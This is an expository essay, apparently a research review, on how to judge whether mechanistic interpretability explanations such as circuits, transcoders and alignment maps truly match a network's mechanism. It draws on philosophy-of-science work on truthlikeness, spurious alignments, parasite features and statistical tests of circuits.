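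They also made six especially difficult cases, in which the broken explanation reproduces the system's normal behaviour. In one, the system computes *m* = 2*x* and then *z* = *m* + 3, while the broken explanation has *m* = 3*x* and *z* = ⅔*m* + 3. Both give *z* = 2*x* + 3, so a metric that compares outputs can't detect the mistake.

Interchange interventions can't reveal the mistake either. Suppose we run the system and the explanation on *x* = 3, but swap in *m* from a run with *x* = 6. In the system, *m* becomes 12 and *z* becomes 15. In the explanation, *m* becomes 18, but *z* again becomes 15. The outputs agree because each receives the value of *m* that it computed itself. To expose the mistake, we have to set *m* to the same number in both. If *m* is 6, the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7.

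One could argue that the broken explanation only expresses *m* in different units. If the alignment map multiplied the system's *m* by 1.5, the explanation would be correct. Méloux and colleagues count it as wrong because they fixed the map in advance, so the verdict depends on the map as well as the equations.

In another case, the explanation leaves out a backup path. In the explanation, *x* determines *m*, *m* determines *y*, and two other variables, *a* and *b*, have no effect. In the system, *y* is 1 if *m* is 1 or if exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1. Normally *a* and *b* are both 0, so the backup path is inactive, and it stays inactive if an experimenter sets both to 1. But if the experimenter sets *m*, *a* and *b* independently at random, the explanation is wrong a quarter of the time, when *m* is 0 and *a* and *b* differ. The backup heads in GPT-2 small raise a similar difficulty,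 since they can look unimportant until someone ablates the main heads.

None of the metrics based on outputs, on sensitivity to inputs, or on information detected all six broken explanations. IIA missed four of them. Causal metrics that left the omitted variables alone missed two, the backup path and a predator–prey system with a hidden food supply. Only the researchers' own metric, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), detected all six. Its formula is

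CAE = average of *D*(explanation(*ν*), translate(system(*u*, *μ*)))

Here *ν* is an intervention on the explanation, *μ* is a matching intervention on the system, and *u* stands for influences from outside the system. *D* measures the distance between the two results, and the average is over random choices of *ν*, *μ* and *u*. A perfect score is 0.

CAE is mostly the average error from causal abstraction, but it adds interventions that put random values into the variables the explanation omits. If the explanation is right, these interventions change nothing, so any effect on the result adds to the error. CAE also sets several variables at once, which can reveal interactions that changing one at a time would miss.

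For most of the systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to distinguish the good explanation from the broken ones. Rare errors take more interventions to find. If an explanation fails on a fraction *p* of interventions, an experimenter needs about 3/*p* of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or about three million if it fails once in a million.

The result is less general than ten systems and thirty metrics might suggest. Only two of the ten systems have omitted variables, so the case for testing omitted variables rests mostly on the two hand-made examples. The people who designed the metric also designed the broken explanations. Méloux and colleagues warn that a bad explanation can still pass CAE if someone makes the alignment map complicated enough.

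In one of the six difficult cases, random values also raised the error of the *correct* explanation, because they sometimes pushed the system into states it never normally reaches. This resembles the context distortion that Geng and colleagues describe. It would probably matter more in GPT-2 small, where an explanation of a single behaviour omits most of the network, so random values would disturb nearly everything. Testing whether the omitted parts matter requires disturbing them, but the result depends on the method used.

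### The same output by another route

A replacement model can produce similar outputs to the original without having a similar mechanism, but some papers treat similar outputs as evidence of a similar mechanism. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLP layers of an image generator with transcoders. The new images resemble the originals except in fine details, and the paper concludes that the transcoders are "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis". *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a replacement model that picks the same most likely next token as the original 98.7% of the time. From this, the paper concludes that a poor replacement is not the reason a certain kind of circuit is missing.

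Toy models show why it is risky to infer from a good score that an explanation has the right mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) starts with a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. The network uses two neurons for each number, one that responds when the number is positive and one that responds when it is negative. A transcoder trained on random lists finds almost exactly these neurons.

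Olah then repeats one list in the training data, whose first three numbers are 1 and the rest 0. The original network processes this list like any other, but the transcoder memorizes it, learning a feature that recognizes the whole list and outputs the whole answer. Training rewards a transcoder for using few features at a time, and this way it can use one instead of three.

To see how the mechanisms differ, suppose the new feature's strength is the sum of the first three numbers minus 2, and the feature adds this strength to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated list, it correctly gives 1, 1 and 1. If we lower the second number to 0.5, it gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 instead of the correct 1, 0.5 and 1. Other features might correct this error, but in the original network the second number has no effect on the first output.

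This suggests comparing how the transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in their input. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. When Olah trained the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian as well as its outputs, the memorized feature disappeared, although some of the other features were still slightly off. He calls the note very preliminary and doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly in real models. Each neuron in those models helps represent several features, so some of the small entries in the Jacobian are side effects that an explanation should ignore.

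*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) applies the same test to an 18-layer language model. Larger transcoders appeared to match the original layer's Jacobian less well than smaller ones. In a separate experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, giving transcoders more computing power helped them imitate the outputs better, though the gains seemed to level off. Together, these results suggest that a replacement can get better at producing the right output while getting worse at producing it in the right way, but it would be useful to see both measurements on one model. A different kind of replacement layer, which applies a few larger transformations instead of many narrow features, matched the Jacobian better. These results are also preliminary.

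Single-layer transcoders can differ from the original model's computation only to a limited extent, because they have to reproduce what it has computed after every layer. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 ICML paper, shows what can go wrong. The researchers built a two-layer network with four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either 1 or −1. The first layer computes whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*. The second layer uses those results to compute whether both pairs differ.

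A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs exactly on all sixteen inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features recognized particular combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. An attribution graph made from this transcoder would have no error nodes, so its replacement and completeness scores would be perfect. But the graph would show two separate one-step calculations, while the network does one calculation in two steps. The network can't produce the final answer without the single neuron in its second layer.

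The training objective encourages this shortcut. It penalizes active features but adds little penalty when an active feature writes to more layers. In one common version, the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes to four layers with strength 1 in each has a combined length of √4, or 2, while four separate features that write to one layer each would have a total of 4.

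It is harder to tell how often this happens in real language models, because their true mechanisms are unknown. One piece of evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B, which can recite the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph of this prediction shows general features for lists of present-tense verbs, plus a smaller contribution specific to the licence. With a cross-layer transcoder, the general features are missing from the graph, and the model seems to use a memorized lookup table. Weakening the general features in the model changed the predicted verb from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. So the general features affect the output, although this doesn't prove that the rest of the first graph is right.

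*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a more mixed result on the year task in GPT-2 small. In the published circuit, certain neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Goodfire found clearly relevant cross-layer transcoder features, including several that respond to larger numbers in a sequence. But the most influential feature promotes high numbers whatever the starting year, so it can promote "62" when the war started in 1790. Another is active only for starting years from 1706 to 1714. Goodfire measured each feature by itself, and the features may make the right comparison together. Even so, the graph would give a reader a different account from the published circuit of how the network compares two years.

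### Do these differences matter?

One reply to these results is that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. If a cross-layer transcoder always gives the same answer as the network, it predicts what the network will do as well as the right mechanism would.

This view has some merit. In one of the difficult cases that Méloux and colleagues constructed, the broken explanation is wrong only about an intermediate value that no input ever produces. It predicts every output correctly, so an experimenter can detect the mistake only by setting that value by hand. Likewise, two programs can multiply by different methods and always give the same answer. An explanation of one would be false of the other, but someone who needs only the products could use either explanation.

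The reply is too narrow for people who change networks as well as run them. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know which part to edit. In the network with two pairs of inputs, removing one neuron in the second layer would be enough, but the transcoder's graph gives no reason to edit that layer. If we widened the reply to cover predictions about edits too, we would mostly be conceding that mechanism matters, because a score that tests predictions about both inputs and edits is very close to CAE.

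Even if we vary only the inputs, an explanation that agrees with that network on familiar examples may disagree on new ones. The network's second layer adds up signals for how much each pair differs, then subtracts a threshold. On the sixteen training inputs, this gives a positive answer only when both pairs differ. But if we set *a* to 2, *b* to −2, and both *c* and *d* to 1, the first layer's signals are 3 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The threshold is 1, so the network outputs 2, a strong "yes", even though *c* and *d* are the same. Someone who understood the mechanism could predict this. The transcoder would also produce an answer, but nothing in its training pushes it towards 2.

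## Does the ranking depend on the vocabulary in which the explanation is written?

The likeness measures count errors in *d*, *s* and *m*. David Miller argued in 1974 that such counts depend on which claims we treat as basic. Restating the same explanations in other terms can reverse their ranking.

Suppose a second researcher describes GPT-2 small with *d* and two new claims:

- *a*: *d* if and only if *s*. In words, the model has both heads that detect the repeated name and heads that suppress attention to it, or it has neither.
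- *b*: *d* if and only if *m*. The model has both detecting heads and copying heads, or it has neither.

Each of the eight possibilities has exactly one description in these terms, so the new vocabulary can express everything the original one can. The whole truth is now written *d* & *a* & *b*.

The explanation that is wrong only about *d* makes *d* false but *s* and *m* true, so *a* and *b* are both false, and one error has become three. The explanation that is wrong about all three original claims makes *d*, *s* and *m* false. Since they agree, *a* and *b* are both true, and only the error about *d* remains.

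| Original vocabulary | Errors | New vocabulary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* & *s* & *m* | 0 | *d* & *a* & *b* | 0 |
| *d* & *s* & not-*m* | 1 | *d* & *a* & not-*b* | 1 |
| not-*d* & *s* & *m* | 1 | not-*d* & not-*a* & not-*b* | 3 |
| not-*d* & not-*s* & *m* | 2 | not-*d* & *a* & not-*b* | 2 |
| not-*d* & not-*s* & not-*m* | 3 | not-*d* & *a* & *b* | 1 |

Changing the vocabulary also changes the scores of incomplete explanations. A researcher who discovers the suppressing heads and asserts only *s* has an average of 1 error in the original vocabulary, compared with 1.5 for the empty statement. In the new vocabulary, the possibilities that *s* allows have 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors. Their average is 1.5, the same as the empty statement's, so a true discovery counts as no progress.

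Miller's own content measure doesn't have this problem, because restating an explanation doesn't change how many possibilities it rules out. The relevant-consequence measures still depend on the vocabulary, since they also start from a list of basic claims.

Logic alone gives no reason to call either vocabulary the basic one. The definitions of *a* and *b* contain "if and only if", but someone who starts with *d*, *a* and *b* can define *s* as "*d* if and only if *a*" and *m* as "*d* if and only if *b*". It can also be reasonable to ask about *a*, since an engineer might well want to know whether two stages of a mechanism always occur together.

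### Are some vocabularies better than others?

One reply is that some terms pick out real properties and others group things arbitrarily. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that developed science would tell us which are which. On this view, errors in *d*, *s* and *m* count, unlike errors in *a* and *b*, because only the first three claims correspond to real divisions in the network.

The drawback is that we may not know which properties are real. Suppose an experiment establishes only *s*, and we want to know whether this supports not-*d* & *s* & *m* over not-*d* & not-*s* & *m*. It does in the original vocabulary, because the two explanations differ only about *s*. But if all three original claims are true, then in the new vocabulary the explanation that gets *s* right has three errors and the other has two. The experimenter can't say which explanation her result supports until she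 knows which vocabulary to use.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we might choose between vocabularies using evidence about which properties are real, perhaps evidence that they enter into genuine causal relations. Such evidence is hard to get for the weather, but researchers can look for it in a network by intervening on any part of it.

Pavel Tichý instead replied that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities. In the original vocabulary, the explanation that is wrong only about *d* differs from the truth on one claim, so it is adjacent to the truth. Its translation differs from the truth on all three claims. If a possibility's relations to its neighbours are part of what makes it that possibility, at least one of the translations must describe a different possibility from its original. The two rankings then don't conflict, because they are rankings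 of different things.

This protects the measure by giving up comparisons we need. Two teams could run the same experiments on GPT-2 small and describe the results in different terms, and one would be close to the truth while the other was far from it, but we would have no shared standard for judging which had done better. Likewise, classical mechanics written with mass and position would not be equivalent to classical mechanics written with mass and momentum. This seems to me worse than the original problem for someone who has to choose between two teams' explanations.

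Peter Gärdenfors's work on concepts offers a more specific test. He proposes that genuine properties occupy convex regions of a space of qualities, meaning regions that contain every point between any two of their points. In the space built from *d*, *s* and *m*, the claim *s* passes this test, but *a* fails because it holds when *d* and *s* are both true or both false and not at the points in between.

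But in the space built from *d*, *a* and *b*, *a* passes and *s* fails. Convexity can decide between the vocabularies only if we have independent evidence about the shape of the space. For human concepts, Gärdenfors has such evidence from linguistic and other empirical data. For a network we have the activations, which are lists of numbers, so they already have distances and directions.

### Any network, any algorithm

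An alignment map links a network's states to an algorithm's variables. It works like a translation manual, so a version of Miller's question applies to it. How much freedom should a researcher have in choosing the map?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with complete freedom the comparison becomes worthless. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

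- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

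Under these conditions, every algorithm that solves the task has some map that aligns it perfectly with the network. With that map, every swap of activations has exactly the effect the algorithm predicts, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

The proof constructs the map. No layer loses information, so the activations at any layer identify the input, and the map can recode them so that each recoded number alone identifies the whole input. This is possible because there are only countably many cases to encode and uncountably many real numbers to use.

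Suppose an experimenter replaces one of these numbers with the corresponding number from a second sentence. No real sentence produces the resulting combination, and the map can translate it back into any activations. The swapped number identifies the second sentence, and the others identify the first. Together they determine the answer the algorithm would give, so the map translates the combination into activations that make the network give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

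The map therefore carries out the algorithm itself, and the network contributes only a record of its input and the capacity to produce each output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

So they tested this on the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues studied. Their algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times (as in "Mary and John … Mary gave it to") or in reversed order. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights and trained small reversible neural networks as alignment maps.

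The maps reached 100% IIA on models of every size with random weights, even though those models can't complete the sentences at all. Among fully trained models, the two smallest, which never learn the task, scored lower than their untrained versions. Because the score can reach 100% on a random network and sometimes falls with training, it does not measure how close the algorithm is to the network's computation.

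Encouragingly, testing on new names exposes at least some false alignments. The researchers measured IIA on sentences the map had not seen in training, but these sentences usually contained familiar names. When they tested on entirely new names, IIA was low. A map that had found a real variable for word order should have worked on those names too.

### What linear maps rule out

Most researchers allow only linear alignment maps, which can rotate and stretch the space of activations but not bend it. If a variable occupies one dimension, any swap under a linear map has the form

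new activations = old activations + (**u** · (source − old)) **v**

"Source" means the activations on the second input. The map measures how far the two inputs' activations differ along a direction **u**, then shifts the first input's activations proportionally along a direction **v**. With a rotation, **u** and **v** are the same.

The proof doesn't work for linear maps, because it needs a map that treats each unnatural combination separately, and a linear map applies one rule to everything. In experiments on the 410-million-weight Pythia model, a complex map scored close to 100% at every stage of training, and even before training began. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability and approached 100% only at the end.

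Using a linear map assumes that networks store information linearly, which is sometimes false. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A bad score under a linear map may therefore mean only that the network stores the variable in a curved form. If a more flexible map scores well, it may be reading that curved form or computing the variable itself.

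This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers faced it earlier with probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never agreed on how complex a probe could be before it started learning the task itself. The paper recommends using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant features linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

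### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from some of the same researchers, showed that linear maps can also find mechanisms that don't exist. It starts with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects ("the key is", "the keys are"). The model has an added neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

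Suppose the new neuron is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". Suppose another activation controls the verb. It is −1 after any singular subject, and the model writes "are" only when it is above 0. A rotation of 45 degrees replaces these two numbers with their sum and their difference (apart from a scaling factor, which we can ignore):

| | Gender neuron | Verb activation | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
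| "The man" | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| "The woman" | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| "The man", with the sum from "the woman" | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row the verb activation is above 0, so the model writes "the man are". The model has no mechanism by which the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, but the experiment seems to show one. The map reads one direction, which separates men from women, and pushes along another, which changes the verb. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

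The researchers prove that some invertible linear map will do this whenever the network has a direction that separates two groups of inputs and a different direction that steers the output. The groups must also be far enough apart that a swap between them pushes the activations across the threshold that changes the output, while a swap within a group does not. They prove a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

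They then found parasites in real models, using maps that rotate all the activations and then apply a linear transformation to two dimensions. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, such a map made gender control verb number. Pure rotations had a weaker effect.

The carry in two-digit addition is a more worrying case because researchers had proposed it as a real mechanism. Mueller and colleagues had little success finding a carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B with rotations, but slightly more flexible maps did far better. A real carry changes the answer by 10. Sutter and colleagues trained maps that used the same information to change the answer by any chosen number from 1 to 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Since the model surely has no mechanism for "carrying" a 7, the success of such maps is weak evidence that it has a carry variable.

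Two further checks supported this diagnosis. First, when the researchers erased the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got 98.8% of its additions right, compared with 99.1% normally. This is strong evidence but not proof, because backup components might have compensated. Second, they plotted ordinary inputs in those two dimensions. For real agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural inputs lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the carry, the inputs differ along one diagonal and the outputs change along the other, so the ordinary difference between the inputs doesn't change the answer.

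This shows that passing an intervention test is not enough to confirm an explanation, even when the map is linear. It doesn't prove that Llama-3.1 8B has no carry variable, since the model could store one non-linearly. I think the most useful control here is to train the same kind of map on a mechanism that nobody believes in, such as the carry of 7, because it shows how easily a false explanation could get the same score.

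### Several explanations of one network

A spurious alignment is a wrong explanation of how the network works. A separate worry is that many different explanations may do equally well on the tests.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list nearly every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in many ways. It could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then combine the results.

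The researchers found 85 circuits in this network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a sequence of logical steps, or 45,543 in total. When the researchers instead started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them, they found 159 minimal alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

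The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. The researchers did not require circuits to be minimal, so two circuits that differ by one redundant connection count separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so the tests have few cases for telling explanations apart, and the effect of extra tasks suggests that richer behaviour leaves fewer competing explanations. But the two algorithms with perfect alignments are different, and choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which is right. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron is reason enough to dismiss an entirely different account.

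They also consider whether uniqueness matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict and control a network could likewise accept more than one explanation. That is reasonable if the explanations also agree about edits and new inputs, but perfect scores on a few tests don't guarantee that they will.

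In real language models, circuits that look different sometimes describe the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C", and should continue with "D". The researchers searched for circuits using words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed set. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared only 37% of their combined connections, but this does not necessarily mean that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

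But repeated searches within one band produced circuits that overlapped by only 39%, so most of the variation came from the search itself. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits improved performance on the other bands 81–97% as much as on that band. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal activity between bands and found it interchangeable.

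A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect real ones, so the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorized pairing. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same methods detected the difference. The researchers did not look for differences between token positions or between features within a component, so the circuits could still differ in those ways.

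The distance between two of these circuits depends on the vocabulary we use to describe them. They are far apart as lists of connections, and each would seem badly wrong if we took the other as the truth, but they are the same when described as steps (find the earlier occurrence, then copy what followed it). For someone who wants to know how the model copies, errors in the steps should count for more than differences between interchangeable connections.

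### Where the comparison with Miller breaks down

We can put Miller's vocabulary into a network and test it with interventions. The small network from earlier computes "*p* and *q*" by adding two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and answering "true" when the sum is above 1.8. After a rotation, the explanation that this network stores *p* and *q* separately passed every swap test.

Now let *e* mean "*p* if and only if *q*". The algorithm "*p* and *e*" gives the same answers as "*p* and *q*" on all four inputs, so running the network can't tell us which one it uses. But the two algorithms make different predictions about swaps. Suppose both inputs are false, so *e* is true. If we swap in a true *p* and leave *e* alone, the algorithm with *e* predicts "true", whereas the algorithm with *q* predicts "false".

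No linear map can make the network satisfy the algorithm with *e*. Consider two swaps:

1. The original run has both inputs false, and we take *p* from a run where only *p* is true. The algorithm with *e* predicts "true", so the swap must raise *h*₁ + *h*₂ from 0 to more than 1.8.
2. The original run has only *q* true, and we take *p* from a run where both are true. Now *e* is false and the prediction is "false", so the swap must leave *h*₁ + *h*₂, which starts at 0.60, at or below 1.8.

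In each case the two runs differ only in *p*, and by the same amount, so a linear map adds the same number to both sums. If adding that number raises 0 above 1.8, it also raises 0.60 above 1.8. With linear maps, then, interventions give a reason to prefer *p* and *q* to Miller's alternative, which logic could not do.

A non-linear map restores the tie, because it can store *p* in one number and *e* in the other, so the algorithm with *e* also passes every swap. Interventions therefore defeat Miller's argument only when combined with a limit on the map. This limit serves the same purpose as the philosophers' distinction between natural and gerrymandered properties.

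For this network, the limit has a justification that Armstrong's reply lacked. The network's next step is to add *h*₁ and *h*₂, so a linear map matches how the network uses those numbers. The justification is weaker for an early layer of a language model, because many non-linear steps lie between that layer and the output.

The same test wouldn't always reject an "if and only if". Sutter and colleagues also studied a network that receives two pairs of items and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. That network computes exactly "the first pair matches if and only if the second does". Whether a term is natural depends on the network and has to be determined by experiment.

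The theorem's unrestricted alignment map also adds information that Miller's translation doesn't. Miller's two definitions are short, lose no information and add none about which explanation is right. They change the ranking without making every explanation look perfect. The unrestricted map includes the answer to every possible swap, so it can give any algorithm for the task a perfect score. This is a good reason to distrust elaborate maps, though it doesn't establish how elaborate is too much.

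Interventions on GPT-2 small give some support to the original vocabulary. An experimenter can change *s* alone by changing what the suppressing heads do while holding the detecting and copying heads fixed. She would have to alter all three groups of heads at once to change *d* while keeping *a* and *b* fixed. This argument assumes that heads are the right units, which the backup heads make doubtful for *m*.

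## Can closeness be estimated when the real mechanism is unknown?

The error counts for *d*, *s* and *m* depend on stipulating which of them are true, and nobody can do that for a real network. Larry Laudan and other philosophers raised this problem as a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. A measure of truthlikeness seems useless because if we can find out the truth about something, we don't need to know how close our theories are to it, and if we can't, we can't find out how close they are either.

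Ilkka Niiniluoto's answer, from 1977, was that we can estimate closeness without knowing the truth. Nobody can observe a bent coin's chance of landing heads, but after enough tosses we can be confident that it is near the observed frequency. To estimate how close a theory *A* is to the truth, we list the possible truths *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, work out how close *A* would be to each, and weight the results by how probable each one is on the evidence *e*:

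expected truthlikeness of *A* = Σᵢ (truthlikeness of *A* if *C*ᵢ is true) × P(*C*ᵢ | *e*)

### Three candidate mechanisms

Suppose a researcher's experiments on GPT-2 small have left three candidates, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The middle columns give the average number of errors each explanation would have if that candidate were true, so lower is better:

| Explanation | *d* & *s* & *m* (40%) | not-*d* & not-*s* & *m* (30%) | not-*d* & *s* & not-*m* (30%) | Expected errors |
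|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* & *s* & *m* | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| not-*d* & *s* & *m* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| *s* & *m* | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| "*d* or not-*d*" (empty) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The explanation with the fewest expected errors, not-*d* & *s* & *m*, isn't one of the candidates, so the researcher already knows it is false. It has the fewest expected errors because it makes only one error whichever candidate is true, while the most probable explanation makes two errors in the 60% of cases where it is wrong. The most probable explanation would have fewer expected errors only if its probability were above one half.

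This answers the dilemma, but the estimate depends on the list of candidate mechanisms and their probabilities. A mechanism that nobody has thought of gets no weight. This is a serious concern for neural networks, since even the tiny XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied had tens of thousands of interpretations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests getting the probabilities from Bayes' rule. The researcher starts with a preference for, say, sparse explanations, and updates it on the network's observed activity. To do this, she has to judge how often a nearly correct explanation should make wrong predictions. If she assumes it never should, one failed prediction reduces an explanation's probability to zero, and almost every explanation of a real network has failed at least once. So she needs some idea of what counts as close before she can estimate closeness.

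### How learning a truth can make an explanation worse

Collecting truths is not a reliable way to avoid using probabilities, because learning a truth can take us further from the right answer. The encyclopedia gives an example. Suppose someone believes that the solar system has either 7 planets or 100. The true number is 8, so her two options are off by 1 and 92, an average of 46.5. She then learns, correctly, that there are more than 7 planets, which leaves only 100 and raises her error to 92.

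The same thing can happen with a circuit. Suppose a researcher is sure that no heads in GPT-2 small detect the repeated name. She also thinks that the model has either both suppressing heads and copying heads or neither. Her explanation allows two possibilities, one with one error and one with three, for an average of two. Then she learns, correctly, that the model has suppressing heads only if it has detecting heads. She concludes that it has no suppressing heads, and therefore no copying heads, which makes her wrong about all three kinds of head.

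By her own estimate, she has made progress. Before the discovery, she expected one error because her two possibilities differed on two claims and she didn't know which possibility was right. Now she expects none. Her expected truthlikeness has risen, which the encyclopedia calls "apparent progress", but her actual truthlikeness has fallen. She could have avoided this by treating the discovery as a reason to doubt not-*d*, but she couldn't tell from the discovery alone which belief to give up.

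### What researchers can measure directly

Researchers have full access to a network, so they can run nearly any experiment on it. They can also randomize its weights to make control networks, or prove theorems about the weights.

This makes it possible to estimate something without assigning probabilities to mechanisms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to choose a set of questions about the network, such as what it would output after a given ablation, and to state how often each kind of question comes up. They also choose which explanations to consider and how to measure a wrong answer. An explanation's error is then

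error = average over questions of *D*(network's answer, explanation's answer)

where *D* is the distance between the two answers. The network supplies the right answers, so anyone can estimate this average from a sample of questions. Like the other scores, though, it can be good even when the mechanism is wrong.

### Tests against random networks

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They used a standard analysis that tested a great many spots in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so by chance some spots seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

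Interpretability methods can likewise find structure in networks that have learned nothing. The paper's remedy is to run the same method on copies of the network with random weights and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell from the activations of BERT, an older language model, whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer easily beat random guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 20 copies of BERT with randomized weights, probably because even random weights preserve a lot of information about which words are in the review. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, those on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomized copies.

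With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes at the usual 5% threshold only if it beats all 20. A few more random networks would give finer *p*-values. Even so, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a very low bar. Passing it shows that the result depends on what the network learned, which is far from showing that the explanation is right.

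### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set stricter tests based on what an ideal circuit would do:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt is unrelated to how well the full model does.
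- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters more than connections added at random.

They applied the tests to six circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled from programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming variables in Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary-and-John sentences | fail | fail | fail |
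| Later years | fail | fail | fail |

The Mary-and-John circuit is still far from arbitrary, since it was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. It is also larger than it needs to be, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect on its faithfulness.

A pass on equivalence or independence is weaker evidence than a failure. Both tests use an ideal circuit as the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes it easier to pass. Suppose a circuit outperforms the model on 80% of prompts, and we tolerate anything from 40% to 60%. With ten prompts, it would probably pass, because even a circuit at the 60% limit would win at least eight about 17% of the time. With a hundred prompts, it would almost certainly fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a bad circuit.

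The equivalence test also depends only on which of the two does better, not by how much. A circuit that scores three logits higher than the model on half the prompts and three lower on the rest would pass, even though it doesn't resemble the model on any of them.

### Certified interventional fidelity

A researcher can report a score with a margin of error instead of a pass or a fail. If she fixes the number of experiments in advance and each gives a score between 0 and 1, a standard formula gives the number she needs to be 95% confident that the average is within *ε* of the true value: ln(40) ÷ (2*ε*²). That is 738 experiments for a margin of 5 percentage points and about 18,400 for a margin of 1 percentage point.

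Researchers often check their results during an experiment and stop when they seem good enough. This invalidates the usual margin of error, because repeated checks make a good result more likely to appear by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses intervals that remain valid under repeated checking. With 95% probability, all the intervals computed during the experiment contain the true average, so researchers can stop at any time. They can also concentrate on interventions they suspect will fail, as long as they give those results less weight to compensate.

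Asiaee tested circuits of different sizes on the Mary-and-John task. The experimenter runs GPT-2 small on an altered prompt, copies in the circuit's activity from the original prompt, and measures how much of the original logit difference returns. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the difference on average. Asiaee needed 102 prompts to certify that the true average was at least 90%, compared with 1,875 using a simpler kind of interval.

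A circuit of three name-copying heads recovered 96.4%, and certifying it at 90% took 110 prompts. These heads' activity on the original prompt already reflects what the detecting and suppressing heads did there, so copying it also copies the results of those earlier steps. The certificate is correct, but it would be badly misleading to read it as evidence that the three heads perform nearly all of the computation.

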